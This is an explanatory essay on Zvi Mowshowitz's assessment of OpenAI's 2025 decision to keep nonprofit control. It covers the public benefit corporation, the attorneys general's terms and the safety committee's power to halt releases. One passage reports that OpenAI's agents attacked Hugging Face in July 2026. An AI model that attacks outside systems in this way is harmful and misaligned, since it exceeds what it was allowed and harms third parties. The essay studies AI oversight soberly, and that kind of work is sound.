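# Zvi Mowshowitz on OpenAI's May 2025 Promise of Nonprofit Control

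## What OpenAI announced in May 2025, and what led to it

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit controlling the company would keep control, while the commercial arm became a public benefit corporation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, responded in *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control*, which appeared two days later on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers in AI safety. He found the new structure "not ideal but ultimately acceptable", provided that the nonprofit's control was real, that it got fair value for what it gave up, and that it spent the money on its original mission.

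### The 2019 structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity under Delaware law, OpenAI, Inc. (the nonprofit). Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The company defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable ...". Donors gave $137 million in cash, according to *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024), but by 2019 OpenAI's leaders estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion.

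So that year the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called the subsidiary a "capped-profit" company. Each investor negotiated in advance a limit on returns, called the profit cap, and anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. For the first round, the cap was 100 times the investment, so a person who put in $1 million could get back at most $100 million.

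The nonprofit's board kept control. Investors and employees signed papers accepting that the company's obligation to its Charter, a short statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the for-profit, and those directors could not vote on questions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The directors owed a fiduciary duty (a legal duty to act in another's interests) to the charitable purpose, and so to the public.

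In November 2023 the board used its power to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. He returned within days, after nearly all of the staff sided with him, and almost all of the board's members have since been replaced. *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, an early 2025 post by an unnamed analyst on the blog Astral Codex Ten, guesses that the episode made investors aware of the risks of nonprofit control, though the analyst was least sure of this part.

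### The December 2024 plan

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to end this arrangement. The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, a stated public benefit, and the interests of other people its conduct affects. Delaware introduced the form in 2013 (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*), and OpenAI's rivals Anthropic and xAI both adopted it. A PBC is not a charity, and the form does not limit what its investors can earn.

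Under the plan, the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hold shares in the PBC, at a valuation set by independent advisers, and would hire its own staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. This would make the nonprofit rich, but it would no longer direct the development of AI. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" at once. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024), he worried that a well-funded nonprofit on the side would give the PBC too much leeway to turn into a "normal company".

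OpenAI wanted to restructure so that it could raise more capital. It wrote that investors were willing to back it but, at this scale, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Its lawyers later told the California attorney general, in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because OpenAI could not offer ordinary, easily understood shares. Those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change of structure. Employees, too, could get ordinary stock elsewhere. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google $75 billion. The lawyers argued that if OpenAI could not keep up, AGI might end up with a few companies that had no charitable mission.

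OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*. An earlier round, from the autumn of 2024, had allowed two years. But most of OpenAI's reasons for restructuring concerned the profit caps and the unusual equity that went with them. OpenAI gave much less reason for changing who had control, chiefly that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission".

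### Why two attorneys general had a say

A charity has no shareholders who can sue when its directors stray from its purpose. In the United States, that job falls largely to state attorneys general, and two of them had authority over OpenAI. The nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware, whose attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware charities. The Delaware Department of Justice described OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity" in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI's headquarters and charitable assets were in California, where the attorney general is mainly responsible under state law for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets.

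Kathy Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024, when news of a conversion first got out, and hired outside lawyers and the financial adviser Moelis. Jennings also wrote to the federal court hearing a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had left in 2018 and now accused it of betraying its founding purpose. According to *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, Jennings told the court that if the deal proved unlawful, Delaware could ask for changes or seek an injunction. Rob Bonta, the California attorney general, was also investigating.

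Both offices heard from many outsiders. Meta asked Bonta to step in in December 2024, and 25 charities did the same in January. On 9 April 2025, a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labor leaders filed a petition that focused on whether the nonprofit would get fair market value for its assets. Musk had offered $97.4 billion in February. OpenAI dismissed the bid as a sham, but the offer made a low price harder to defend.

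### The "Not For Private Gain" letter

The letter that Mowshowitz singles out took a different approach. Not For Private Gain (2025), a group whose name echoes a phrase in the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, addressed it to Jennings and Bonta on 17 April and published it on 23 April. More than 30 people signed it, including nine former OpenAI employees by Goldman's count. Other signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Lucian Bebchuk.

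Their legal argument leaned on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware decision under which the people who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An act that plainly threatens the purpose lies outside the charity's powers, even if disinterested directors approve it. The signatories then compared six safeguards in the existing structure with what they could learn of the plan:

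| Safeguard | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Profit ranks below the charitable purpose | Yes | No |
| Leaders owe the purpose a duty that the attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No |
| Caps on investors' profits, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Yes | Reportedly no |
| Commitment to a majority of independent directors | Yes | Unknown |
| AGI, once developed, belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | Not by default |
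| "Stop-and-assist" commitment | Yes | Unknown |

The last of these is a promise in the Charter that if another project that shares OpenAI's values and concern for safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and help it. Losing the second safeguard would have directly affected the two attorneys general, who would have lost their authority over whoever was developing the technology. Only the PBC's shareholders could then have sued over the balance between profit and public benefit, and they have an obvious interest in profit. The signatories had also found a 2019 remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, explaining that the company had not simply become a PBC because it needed to write its own rules, including capped returns and "Full control to OpenAI Nonprofit".

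The signatories differed from the April petitioners on price. They wrote that whether the nonprofit got fair value was "not the core question", because no sum could buy back comparable influence over AGI. They asked the attorneys general to imagine a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology that sold its control of the Manhattan Project to a company in 1943 to pursue other good works. They also pointed out that the plan put no price on control, since the nonprofit would only swap its existing economic interest for shares of supposedly equal value.

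The signatories answered OpenAI's argument that it needed to compete by saying that the charity's purpose was not to win market share. The argument works only if humanity is better off when OpenAI reaches AGI before its rivals, and the signatories thought the main reason to believe this was the duty to the public that OpenAI proposed to drop. This is the main disagreement between the two sides. OpenAI could cite its Charter, which says it must be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI turns out. That supports raising money, but the signatories' narrower point was that OpenAI had never explained why a simpler capital structure required the nonprofit to give up control.

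They asked Jennings and Bonta to put 13 questions to the company, stop the planned restructuring and keep the safeguards. They also asked for changes to the board, since the safeguards had evidently not kept management from trying to remove them. They wanted the removal of any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision, a majority of directors with no financial interest in the for-profit, and enough staff, budget and information for the board to oversee a company valued at $300 billion. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the nonprofit "will be strengthened" and that the new PBC would resemble Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The group replied that none of the former employees who signed worked at Anthropic.

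### The announcement of 5 May

Twelve days after the letter became public, OpenAI changed course. *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025) presented four points from Bret Taylor, the board chair, followed by a letter from Altman to employees. The nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the company. The for-profit would become a PBC. The nonprofit would control the PBC and be "a large shareholder" in it, and the PBC would have the same mission as the nonprofit.

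The first point reversed the December plan, but much of the rest came from that plan. OpenAI kept the PBC, the nonprofit's exchange of its old interest for stock, and the charitable programs in health, education and science. It also still planned to end the profit caps, which Altman's letter covered in a phrase about moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". Altman wrote that caps had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but did not in a world with many.

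Investors seem to have taken the change calmly. Altman told reporters that it might be easier to raise money as a "fully normal company" but that the new plan was "well over the bar" of what OpenAI needed. The Decoder (2025) reported that by 7 May Altman was saying SoftBank still meant to invest up to $30 billion. The claim comes from Altman rather than SoftBank, but it fits the signatories' suspicion that investors' demands had never required the nonprofit to give up control.

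The announcement left much unsettled. Taylor declined to say how large the nonprofit's stake would be. He told reporters only that the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, who at first would probably be the same people as its own. Of the six safeguards, OpenAI had clearly settled only one, by removing the caps. Taylor said the PBC would have to consider "both shareholders and the mission", without saying which came first, and neither he nor Altman addressed who would own AGI or what would happen to the promise to stop and assist. On 15 May OpenAI's lawyers added that the nonprofit could remove PBC directors at any time and that a sale or a change of mission would need its consent. These powers would let the nonprofit choose directors and block certain decisions, but not run the company directly.

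The plan was also not final. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor in the preceding years, had not yet agreed to it. Axios reported in *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* that Jennings promised to check that the nonprofit "retains appropriate control". Bonta's office called the review "an ongoing matter".

OpenAI explained the reversal in one sentence, saying the board had decided "after hearing from civic leaders" and after "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general. Mowshowitz read this as a tacit admission that the original plan was illegal, and thought the "Not For Private Gain" letter "plausibly was a major causal factor" in those conversations. Mowshowitz also allowed that the nonprofit's board might have finally looked hard at the proposal and at how people were reacting to it.

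The attorneys general's role is well documented, and both sides give similar accounts of it. Delaware's Department of Justice wrote in October 2025 that the new plan followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. There is less evidence that the letter had an effect. OpenAI did not say which civic leaders it had heard from, and Jennings credited no outside group. The Delaware review was already six months old when the signatories wrote. Bonta's investigation was older still, judging by the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), which gives its length as a year and a half. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that lawyers for the two states argued that the public mission had to survive the restructuring. The signatories argued this too, but the states' lawyers could have reached the same position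 from charity law alone.

The timing fits Mowshowitz's reading, but it fits others equally well. The petition of 9 April came just before the letter, and in the week before the announcement a federal judge let some of Musk's claims go forward to trial. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Without an account of what the two offices told OpenAI that April, the evidence shows little more than that Mowshowitz's reading is plausible.

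## Mowshowitz's argument: acceptable in principle, on three conditions

Mowshowitz was open to the May plan partly because he saw real drawbacks in the 2019 structure, which he called "bizarre and complex". He thought it did important good things, some of which the new arrangement would break, but it also made OpenAI much harder to invest in. Investors with capped returns usually want a larger share for the same money, so OpenAI had to give away more of the company to people who mainly wanted profit. Ordinary stock could therefore be a fair compromise, as long as OpenAI introduced it fairly and did not use it as "a backdoor to further shifts".

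One commenter on LessWrong thought it was almost entirely good that OpenAI was hard to invest in. The commenter reasoned that when investors' money is scarce, OpenAI has to build products people will pay for, which leaves less effort for the more dangerous research toward AGI. The commenter gave no evidence that product work slows research, and it may well speed it up, since product revenue pays for research. But the comment does point to a gap in Mowshowitz's argument, because the compromise only makes sense if a better-funded OpenAI is tolerable, and he did not argue for that in the post.

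### The three conditions

Mowshowitz would accept the deal only if the nonprofit:

- has robust control that lets it guide the development of AI in practice as well as in theory;
- gets a share of the profits that matches the value of its old interests; and
- spends that money on its original mission, rather than on generic philanthropy or on what amounts to marketing for OpenAI.

Mowshowitz wanted strong control because the nonprofit has to affect key decisions as they happen. If OpenAI is about to release a model that may be dangerous, the ability to win a shareholder vote will not help much. He thought control through voting shares alone would be "a massive downgrade" from the board's existing power, "which already wasn't so great". On the mission, he saw signs that OpenAI wanted the nonprofit to buy AI services for other charities, which would make its money "effectively useless".

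By Mowshowitz's wording, the deal had to meet all three conditions, but he did not give them equal weight. He wrote that a nonprofit with useless funds could still act meaningfully through its control. He still put control above money after the October 2025 terms came out. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* (2025), he was "deeply disappointed" by the money but "reasonably happy" with the provisions on control, which he thought would matter more than the nonprofit's share of the profits if they lasted and the nonprofit used them wisely. On a strict reading of his May post, the deal had failed, since he believed OpenAI had badly underpaid the nonprofit. But he wrote that whether it was a good deal "depends on your baseline".

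### The ratchet

Mowshowitz did not expect any settlement to last. "The ratchet only goes one way", he wrote. Commercial interests would keep pressing for more control and more of the profits, citing necessity each time, and the nonprofit's defenders would be "playing defense, forever". He reasoned that because the nonprofit's power over the company is not standard, there is always pressure to get rid of it. In October he added that giving up financial rights tends to lead to giving up control.

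Mowshowitz counted the May 2025 reversal as a victory. Whether it contradicts his claim depends on whether the outcome is compared with the December 2024 plan or the 2019 structure. The nonprofit did far better than it would have under the December 2024 plan, but that plan never took effect. Compared with the 2019 structure, the nonprofit was about to lose the profit caps, and OpenAI had not promised that the mission would still rank above profit. Mowshowitz later compared the outcome to persuading a mugger to take half your money instead of all of it.

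So the reversal shows that outsiders can stop the ratchet, but not that it can turn back. There is a little evidence that it can. In May 2025 Taylor expected the nonprofit and the PBC to start with the same directors. The October 2025 terms gave the nonprofit a year to have at least two directors who did not sit on the PBC's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board. He has only a non-voting observer's seat at the PBC. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign page by critics of the company, points out that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors, all except Christiano and Zico Kolter, still sit on both boards.

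The nonprofit made this small gain because the attorneys general, who had also prompted the May reversal, required it. The evidence so far suggests that state supervision does more to protect the nonprofit's position than its own board does.

Mowshowitz was willing to accept a compromise, though he conceded in the post that this one would strengthen the commercial side "compared to doing nothing". He doubted that doing nothing was possible for long. In October he wrote that the old situation "was not sustainable in practice given prior events".

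### Altman's influence over the board

The nonprofit can use its powers only if its directors choose to. Mowshowitz described the nine directors as "very friendly to Altman". But he expected them to have "real limits" because they were established professionals, whom he called "Responsible Authority Figures of a type".

A LessWrong commenter objected that this same board had been on track to approve the December plan, which Mowshowitz found completely unacceptable. The objection is strong because the directors changed course only after the attorneys general stepped in, so the reversal is little evidence of what they would do on their own. By October Mowshowitz had moved closer to the commenter's view, calling the board "essentially captured by Altman" and noting that its vote for the recapitalization was unanimous.

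Another commenter argued that the formal structure hardly matters, because Altman holds the real power either way. In November 2023 the staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft, and any new board would remember it. That episode is good evidence that a board cannot easily dismiss a chief executive whom the staff support, but weaker evidence about smaller decisions, such as delaying a release, which the staff might accept. *The OpenAI Governance Transition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that responds to Mowshowitz's October essay, argues that formal responsibilities deserve more attention because they shape AI companies' incentives.

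### Permission to do the right thing

Mowshowitz still saw three reasons for hope. Public pressure had worked, at least this once. The nonprofit was in a better position than before, and OpenAI could less easily argue that it had to restructure or lose its funding. But in October he was still answering the claim that investors might ask for their money back unless OpenAI completed the recapitalization. He doubted that people who had invested at a valuation below $200 billion would do this when the company was now worth $500 billion.

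His remaining reason was that the structure would let OpenAI's leaders do the right thing if they wanted to. He thought OpenAI could probably still "weasel out" of most of its obligations. But if Altman decided to hold back a profitable model because it was dangerous, Mowshowitz expected the board to back him and the structure to protect him from investors and lawsuits. He stressed that this was very different from expecting the board to stop Altman if he acted "recklessly or greedily".

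Mowshowitz valued this permission because he thought ordinary companies have "an obligation, and will face tremendous pressure, to do the wrong thing", certainly when that maximizes short-term shareholder value. The pressure is real, but he overstates the obligation. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider other people's interests only as far as this helps stockholders, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). But Delaware courts do not second-guess directors who are well informed and have no personal stake in the decision. A board that delayed a dangerous model could usually argue that it was protecting the company's long-term value. The law is much stricter when directors sell control of an ordinary company, because they must then seek the best price reasonably available.

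A PBC's directors have more freedom than this even without a nonprofit above them, because profit is only one of the interests they must balance. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, they meet their duties to stockholders if their decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would ...". Stockholders can sue over how directors balance these interests only if they own at least 2% of the shares, which would be worth $10 billion at a $500 billion valuation. If OpenAI listed its shares on a stock exchange, stockholders with at least $2 million worth could sue.

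When Mowshowitz wrote, no court had ruled on what a PBC's directors owe its stockholders. He quoted Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, who feared that investors in the PBC could sue for more profit. The first ruling came on 29 July 2026 and favored the directors. MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students pay for their education, urgently needed cash. It let two lenders convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in its 2021 funding round. This could raise their stake from about 25% to 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the directors had not looked hard enough for a better deal.

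The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case. As Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026), the court held that PBC directors cannot aim only for the best value for stockholders, even in a sale of control. The stockholders had also challenged only the financial side of the decision and did not claim that the directors were uninformed about the other interests.

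A dispute over a delayed AI model could go differently, especially if the directors had a personal stake in the outcome. But the ruling suggests that much of the protection from lawsuits comes from being a PBC, and OpenAI would have been one under the December 2024 plan too.

Nonprofit control mainly adds protection for directors against being voted out by investors. In an ordinary PBC, stockholders elect and remove the directors, so they can replace a board that gives up profit without suing anyone. Anthropic made this point in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which also said that the PBC form allows directors to consider the public but does not make them answer to it. Anthropic did not think being a PBC was enough, so it gave a trust, run by people with no financial interest in the company, the power to choose what would eventually be a majority of its board. At OpenAI, the nonprofit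 would choose the PBC's directors, so investors could not vote out a cautious board.

This protection matters only if OpenAI's leaders want to give up profit for safety and investors would otherwise stop them. A LessWrong commenter doubted that investors have that much power, noting that Tesla's have not been able to restrain Musk. Mowshowitz believed that Altman and many of OpenAI's technical staff know the dangers and want humanity to survive, but he gave no evidence of what Altman privately thinks. Pressure also comes from rivals and employees. Nonprofit control does not make rivals release their models more slowly or change the incentives of employees whose wealth depends on the company's shares.

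The permission therefore makes almost no difference if management lacks the will to use it. The nonprofit's board would have to overrule management, and Mowshowitz was not counting on that.

### The comparison with the Preparedness Framework

Mowshowitz compared OpenAI's governance to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company tracks and prepares for dangerous capabilities in its models. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement, and calls for safeguards when a model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level in one of these areas. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a review of the first version, Mowshowitz had already written that the framework depended on OpenAI "honoring its spirit and not gaming the metrics".

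He was more critical of the second version, which he called a "trust us" document in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025). An internal safety group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision to release a model, and can do so without the group. Leadership can also rewrite the framework. For example, the second version dropped the first's coverage of models' ability to persuade people. The board can overrule Altman or dismiss him, but Mowshowitz thought the events of November 2023 had shown that these powers meant little in practice.

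He expected the nonprofit's control to work the same way. He considered the framework "a deeply flawed but valuable document" if the people with power follow its spirit, and worthless if they discard it. *OpenAI Report Card* gives a later example of how much depends on management, reporting that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company can follow such a framework without a team of that name, but nothing in the framework stopped management from dissolving the team.

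The comparison fits the May 2025 announcement better than the October 2025 terms. OpenAI can revise its own framework whenever it likes, but it signed the terms with the California attorney general, who can take it to court. The terms also require, rather than just permit, the PBC's directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. Mowshowitz welcomed this requirement but still thought the terms would matter only if the directors took their duties seriously.

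### Working backward from a solution

All this fell well short of what Mowshowitz wanted. Replying to Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee who had called the company's Charter a relic, he complained that people no longer ask what problems humanity will face, work out what would solve them, and try to do it. "We are no longer trying to backward chain from a win", he wrote. In his view, people were at best building institutions that might allow those in charge to make the right choice when the time came.

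The post does not describe an institution where safety doesn't depend on one person's goodwill, but Mowshowitz's review of the framework includes part of such a design. He wanted four separate parties to be able to stop a release or a training run: the Preparedness team, the internal safety group, the company's leadership and the board.

OpenAI's original structure was itself an attempt to plan ahead, with mixed results. The board lost to Altman in November 2023, but the attorneys general could still step in on the charity's behalf in 2025. A Substack reader quoted an Astral Codex Ten passage that praised Altman for expecting to be tempted to turn the charity into an ordinary company, and for designing a structure good enough to defeat his own later attempt.

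### Whether failing grades discourage improvement

Mowshowitz ended by asking whether OpenAI was "getting passing grades so far" and answered "Oh, hell no", although he thought many of its competitors were doing vastly worse. A Substack reader worried that such grades could backfire, because OpenAI's staff may stop caring what safety advocates think if they expect to fail whatever they do. The reader suggested responding more warmly to improvements while staying honest about specific failures.

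Another reader agreed about the warmth but defended the harsh verdict. This reader argued that it is very hard to predict how a statement will affect other people, and that choosing words for their effect instead of their truth is somewhat distasteful. A more practical answer is that the May reversal came after pressure from the attorneys general, whereas the objection assumes that criticism works by changing how OpenAI's staff feel about their critics. Harsh criticism can be useful if it persuades officials like the attorneys general, even when it annoys the company.

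## Control: choosing directors or directing the company

Mowshowitz's first condition was that the nonprofit should be able to guide OpenAI in practice. Its ability to do so depends largely on whether it has management control or voting control. Management control is the power to direct the company's decisions, and the nonprofit had it before October 2025. Voting control is the power to choose the directors, who then make those decisions. The May 2025 announcement used the word "control" for both.

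### Stopping a dangerous release

Suppose OpenAI is about to release a model that will make money but that the nonprofit considers dangerous. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit's board could forbid the release because the nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which had the power to run the for-profit. Investors had accepted that the mission came before profit, so they would have had little ground to complain. If the nonprofit's directors let the release go ahead for commercial reasons, the attorneys general could sue them.

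With voting control alone, the nonprofit cannot give that order. It has to persuade the PBC's directors and, if they refuse, replace them and hope the new ones decide differently. The company may have released the model by then. The litigator Tyler Whitmer discussed this case in *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin*, an interview 80,000 Hours recorded on 13 May 2025. He said the nonprofit had its "hand on the lever" at the time, but under the new plan would only help choose who controlled it.

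Whitmer had just co-written Not For Private Gain (2025), a follow-up to the April letter. It assumed that OpenAI would set up an ordinary Delaware PBC, since the company had published few details. The old duty to put the mission first would then disappear unless OpenAI wrote it into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding document.

Choosing the directors would not solve this, because directors appointed by the nonprofit have the same duties as those appointed by investors. If the nonprofit fired directors for putting profit first, their replacements would face the same facts and "might be required to make the same choice". The attorneys general would lose influence too, because their authority over charities reaches only the nonprofit's board. As the April letter had warned, enforcing the mission would fall to the PBC's shareholders, and there was no reported case of a shareholder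 doing so.

The argument about replacement directors is weaker than it looks, because PBC directors need not aim only for the best financial result, as the MPower ruling later confirmed. New directors who stopped a release on good evidence of danger would be fairly safe from the investor lawsuits that Wiblin feared. The 80,000 Hours summary of the interview overstates the law in concluding that, by default, PBC directors "cannot legally prioritise public interest over profits". The real problem was that nobody could make the new directors stop the release, even though they would be free to do so.

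### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's lawyers defended the new structure in their letter to Bonta of 15 May, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They wrote that the PBC would operate under the nonprofit's control "just as the Capped-Profit Enterprise does today", citing the nonprofit's powers to appoint and dismiss PBC directors and to block certain major decisions. They compared OpenAI to Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser. They also argued that the nonprofit's board had grown stronger since November 2023, with five new independent directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline.

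The power to dismiss directors at will matters a lot, because directors who know they could lose their seats tomorrow have a good reason to listen. But the lawyers conceded in the same letter that PBC directors must weigh shareholders' interests. Lovely (2025), the journalist who obtained the letter, pointed out in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* that the nonprofit's board had no duty to consider shareholders' profits at all. The new structure therefore differed from the old one in the respect the critics cared about most.

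Lovely also thought the revised plan was meant to placate investors as well as critics. He reported that SoftBank's finance chief had said on an earnings call that, from SoftBank's perspective, "nothing has really changed". The remark is suggestive, but SoftBank may have been thinking mostly of its financial terms, which the May announcement left largely unchanged.

### What the October 2025 terms changed

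The two attorneys general agreed not to object to the recapitalization only after OpenAI accepted a list of conditions, set out most fully in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The nonprofit's power comes from its Class N stock, which is separate from its ordinary equity. While the nonprofit holds this stock, it alone appoints the PBC's directors. The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission, sell the company or, with some exceptions, issue new shares that carry votes for directors.

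Aguilar and Bracy (2026) observe in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the nonprofit could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the PBC's board. They belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and nonprofit groups.

The nonprofit can also give up the Class N stock if its board decides to. Mowshowitz asked what would happen if Altman wanted that. The terms partly address this by requiring the nonprofit to give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to an amendment that weakens the Class N rights. The notice gives the state time to go to court, but not a veto.

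Both the nonprofit and the shareholders can remove directors, although Mowshowitz read the terms as giving only the nonprofit that power. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which draws on the PBC's certificate of incorporation, shareholders need a two-thirds vote to remove a director and cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

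Such a vote would be hard to win. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit held 26% of the PBC and Microsoft about 27% when the recapitalization closed. If every share carried one vote and the nonprofit opposed the removal, owners of about 90% of the remaining shares, including Microsoft, would have to support it. The nonprofit would also choose the replacement, so investors who removed a cautious director could not install a compliant one. Removal would become easier if new share issues diluted the nonprofit's stake.

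The terms deal most directly with the case of the dangerous model. On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board, can require safety measures or halt a release, even when the company's risk thresholds would permit the release. The terms also call for a contract between the PBC and the nonprofit that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has no seat on the PBC's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

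| | 2019 structure | Ordinary PBC with voting control | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the nonprofit stop a release directly? | Yes | No | Yes, through the committee |
| What must the company's decision-makers consider? | The mission comes first | A balance of mission, shareholders and others affected | Only the mission on safety and security, a balance on everything else |
| Can the nonprofit direct other business decisions? | Yes | No | No |
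| What can the attorneys general enforce? | The nonprofit's duties, which cover the whole business | The nonprofit's duties in using its votes | The nonprofit's duties in using its powers, and the terms themselves |

The nonprofit got back something close to management control, but only over safety and security issues. The extent of that control depends on what counts as such an issue, and Aguilar and Bracy note that the PBC's certificate does not define this. The Midas Project, a critic of OpenAI that Mowshowitz quoted, expected the company to treat matters such as release schedules and the allocation of computing power as ordinary business.

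The wording gives some protection against this, because the mission-only duty covers all decisions that the committee's members make in that role. The PBC therefore cannot take a matter away from the committee just by calling it commercial. However, a September 2024 board resolution sets out the committee's detailed powers, and it was still not public when Not For Private Gain reviewed the terms.

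### How the critics judged the terms

Mowshowitz found the provisions on control "better than I expected" and thought they had "real teeth". His approval depended on OpenAI honoring the spirit of the terms. One observer he cited had doubted that the nonprofit would be able to replace the PBC's directors at all. Mowshowitz would "very much have liked" the nonprofit to be able to appoint and fire the chief executive directly. It has to work through the PBC's board instead, and he thought this extra step would make a big difference in a fast-moving situation.

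Not For Private Gain came to a similar view. The group called the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, but "a significant downgrade" from management control. In May it had asked for a duty to put the mission first in everything, and for the power to fire executives as well as directors. The outcome limited the duty to safety and security, and the power to directors. The group regretted that the duty did not explicitly cover other areas where profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying, and that the nonprofit had lost its right to govern AGI.

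The group was more hopeful about state supervision. The attorneys general had less legal reach than before because the nonprofit controlled less of the business, but they now had specific promises to enforce and regular meetings with OpenAI, so they might supervise it more closely in practice.

The group doubted that part-time directors could oversee thousands of employees without full-time staff and outside experts. This concern seems at least as important as the wording of the terms. The committee can halt a release only if it learns of a problem in time, and most of what it knows comes from the company.

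### The overlap between the two boards

In June 2026 OpenAI listed eight directors of the nonprofit, all of whom except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI defended this overlap as a way to "avoid fragmented governance". The argument has some merit, because directors who sit on both boards have the same information in both roles. If they decide as nonprofit directors that a release should stop, they can vote the same way on the PBC's board the same day.

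The drawback is that the nonprofit's main power is much weaker, since the directors who would have to fire the PBC's board would mostly be firing themselves. Not For Private Gain warned that if these directors put the PBC first, the power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless". The terms require the directors to take yearly training on their two sets of duties from the PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

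*OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI has met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It counts 11 directors, which implies that two people besides Paul Christiano have joined since the June list.

The campaign treats Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026 as meeting the requirement for a second nonprofit-only director about six weeks before the deadline. It was closer to seven weeks, and the requirement is less clear than the campaign suggests. Delaware's Department of Justice asked only for two directors who do not serve on the PBC's board, which Christiano's appointment satisfies. But the California memorandum specifies "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" in addition to Kolter.

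If "current" refers to October 2025, an existing director should have left the PBC's board. OpenAI seemed to expect this, since it wrote that a second director would "transition" to serving only the nonprofit. By the campaign's count, no existing director has made that move. But "current" could also mean a director in office at the deadline. There is no sign that Bonta has objected.

Christiano may in any case be more useful to the nonprofit than an existing director who gave up a seat. In November 2025 Not For Private Gain listed the appointment of an independent director with relevant expertise as one sign that OpenAI took its new structure seriously. Christiano has that expertise and joined the Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a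 year and 15% within three. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable.

The campaign suspects that the appointment was a public relations move, because it came during an uproar over OpenAI's safety. The timing is also consistent with the board having realized it needed more expertise.

### The Hugging Face break-in

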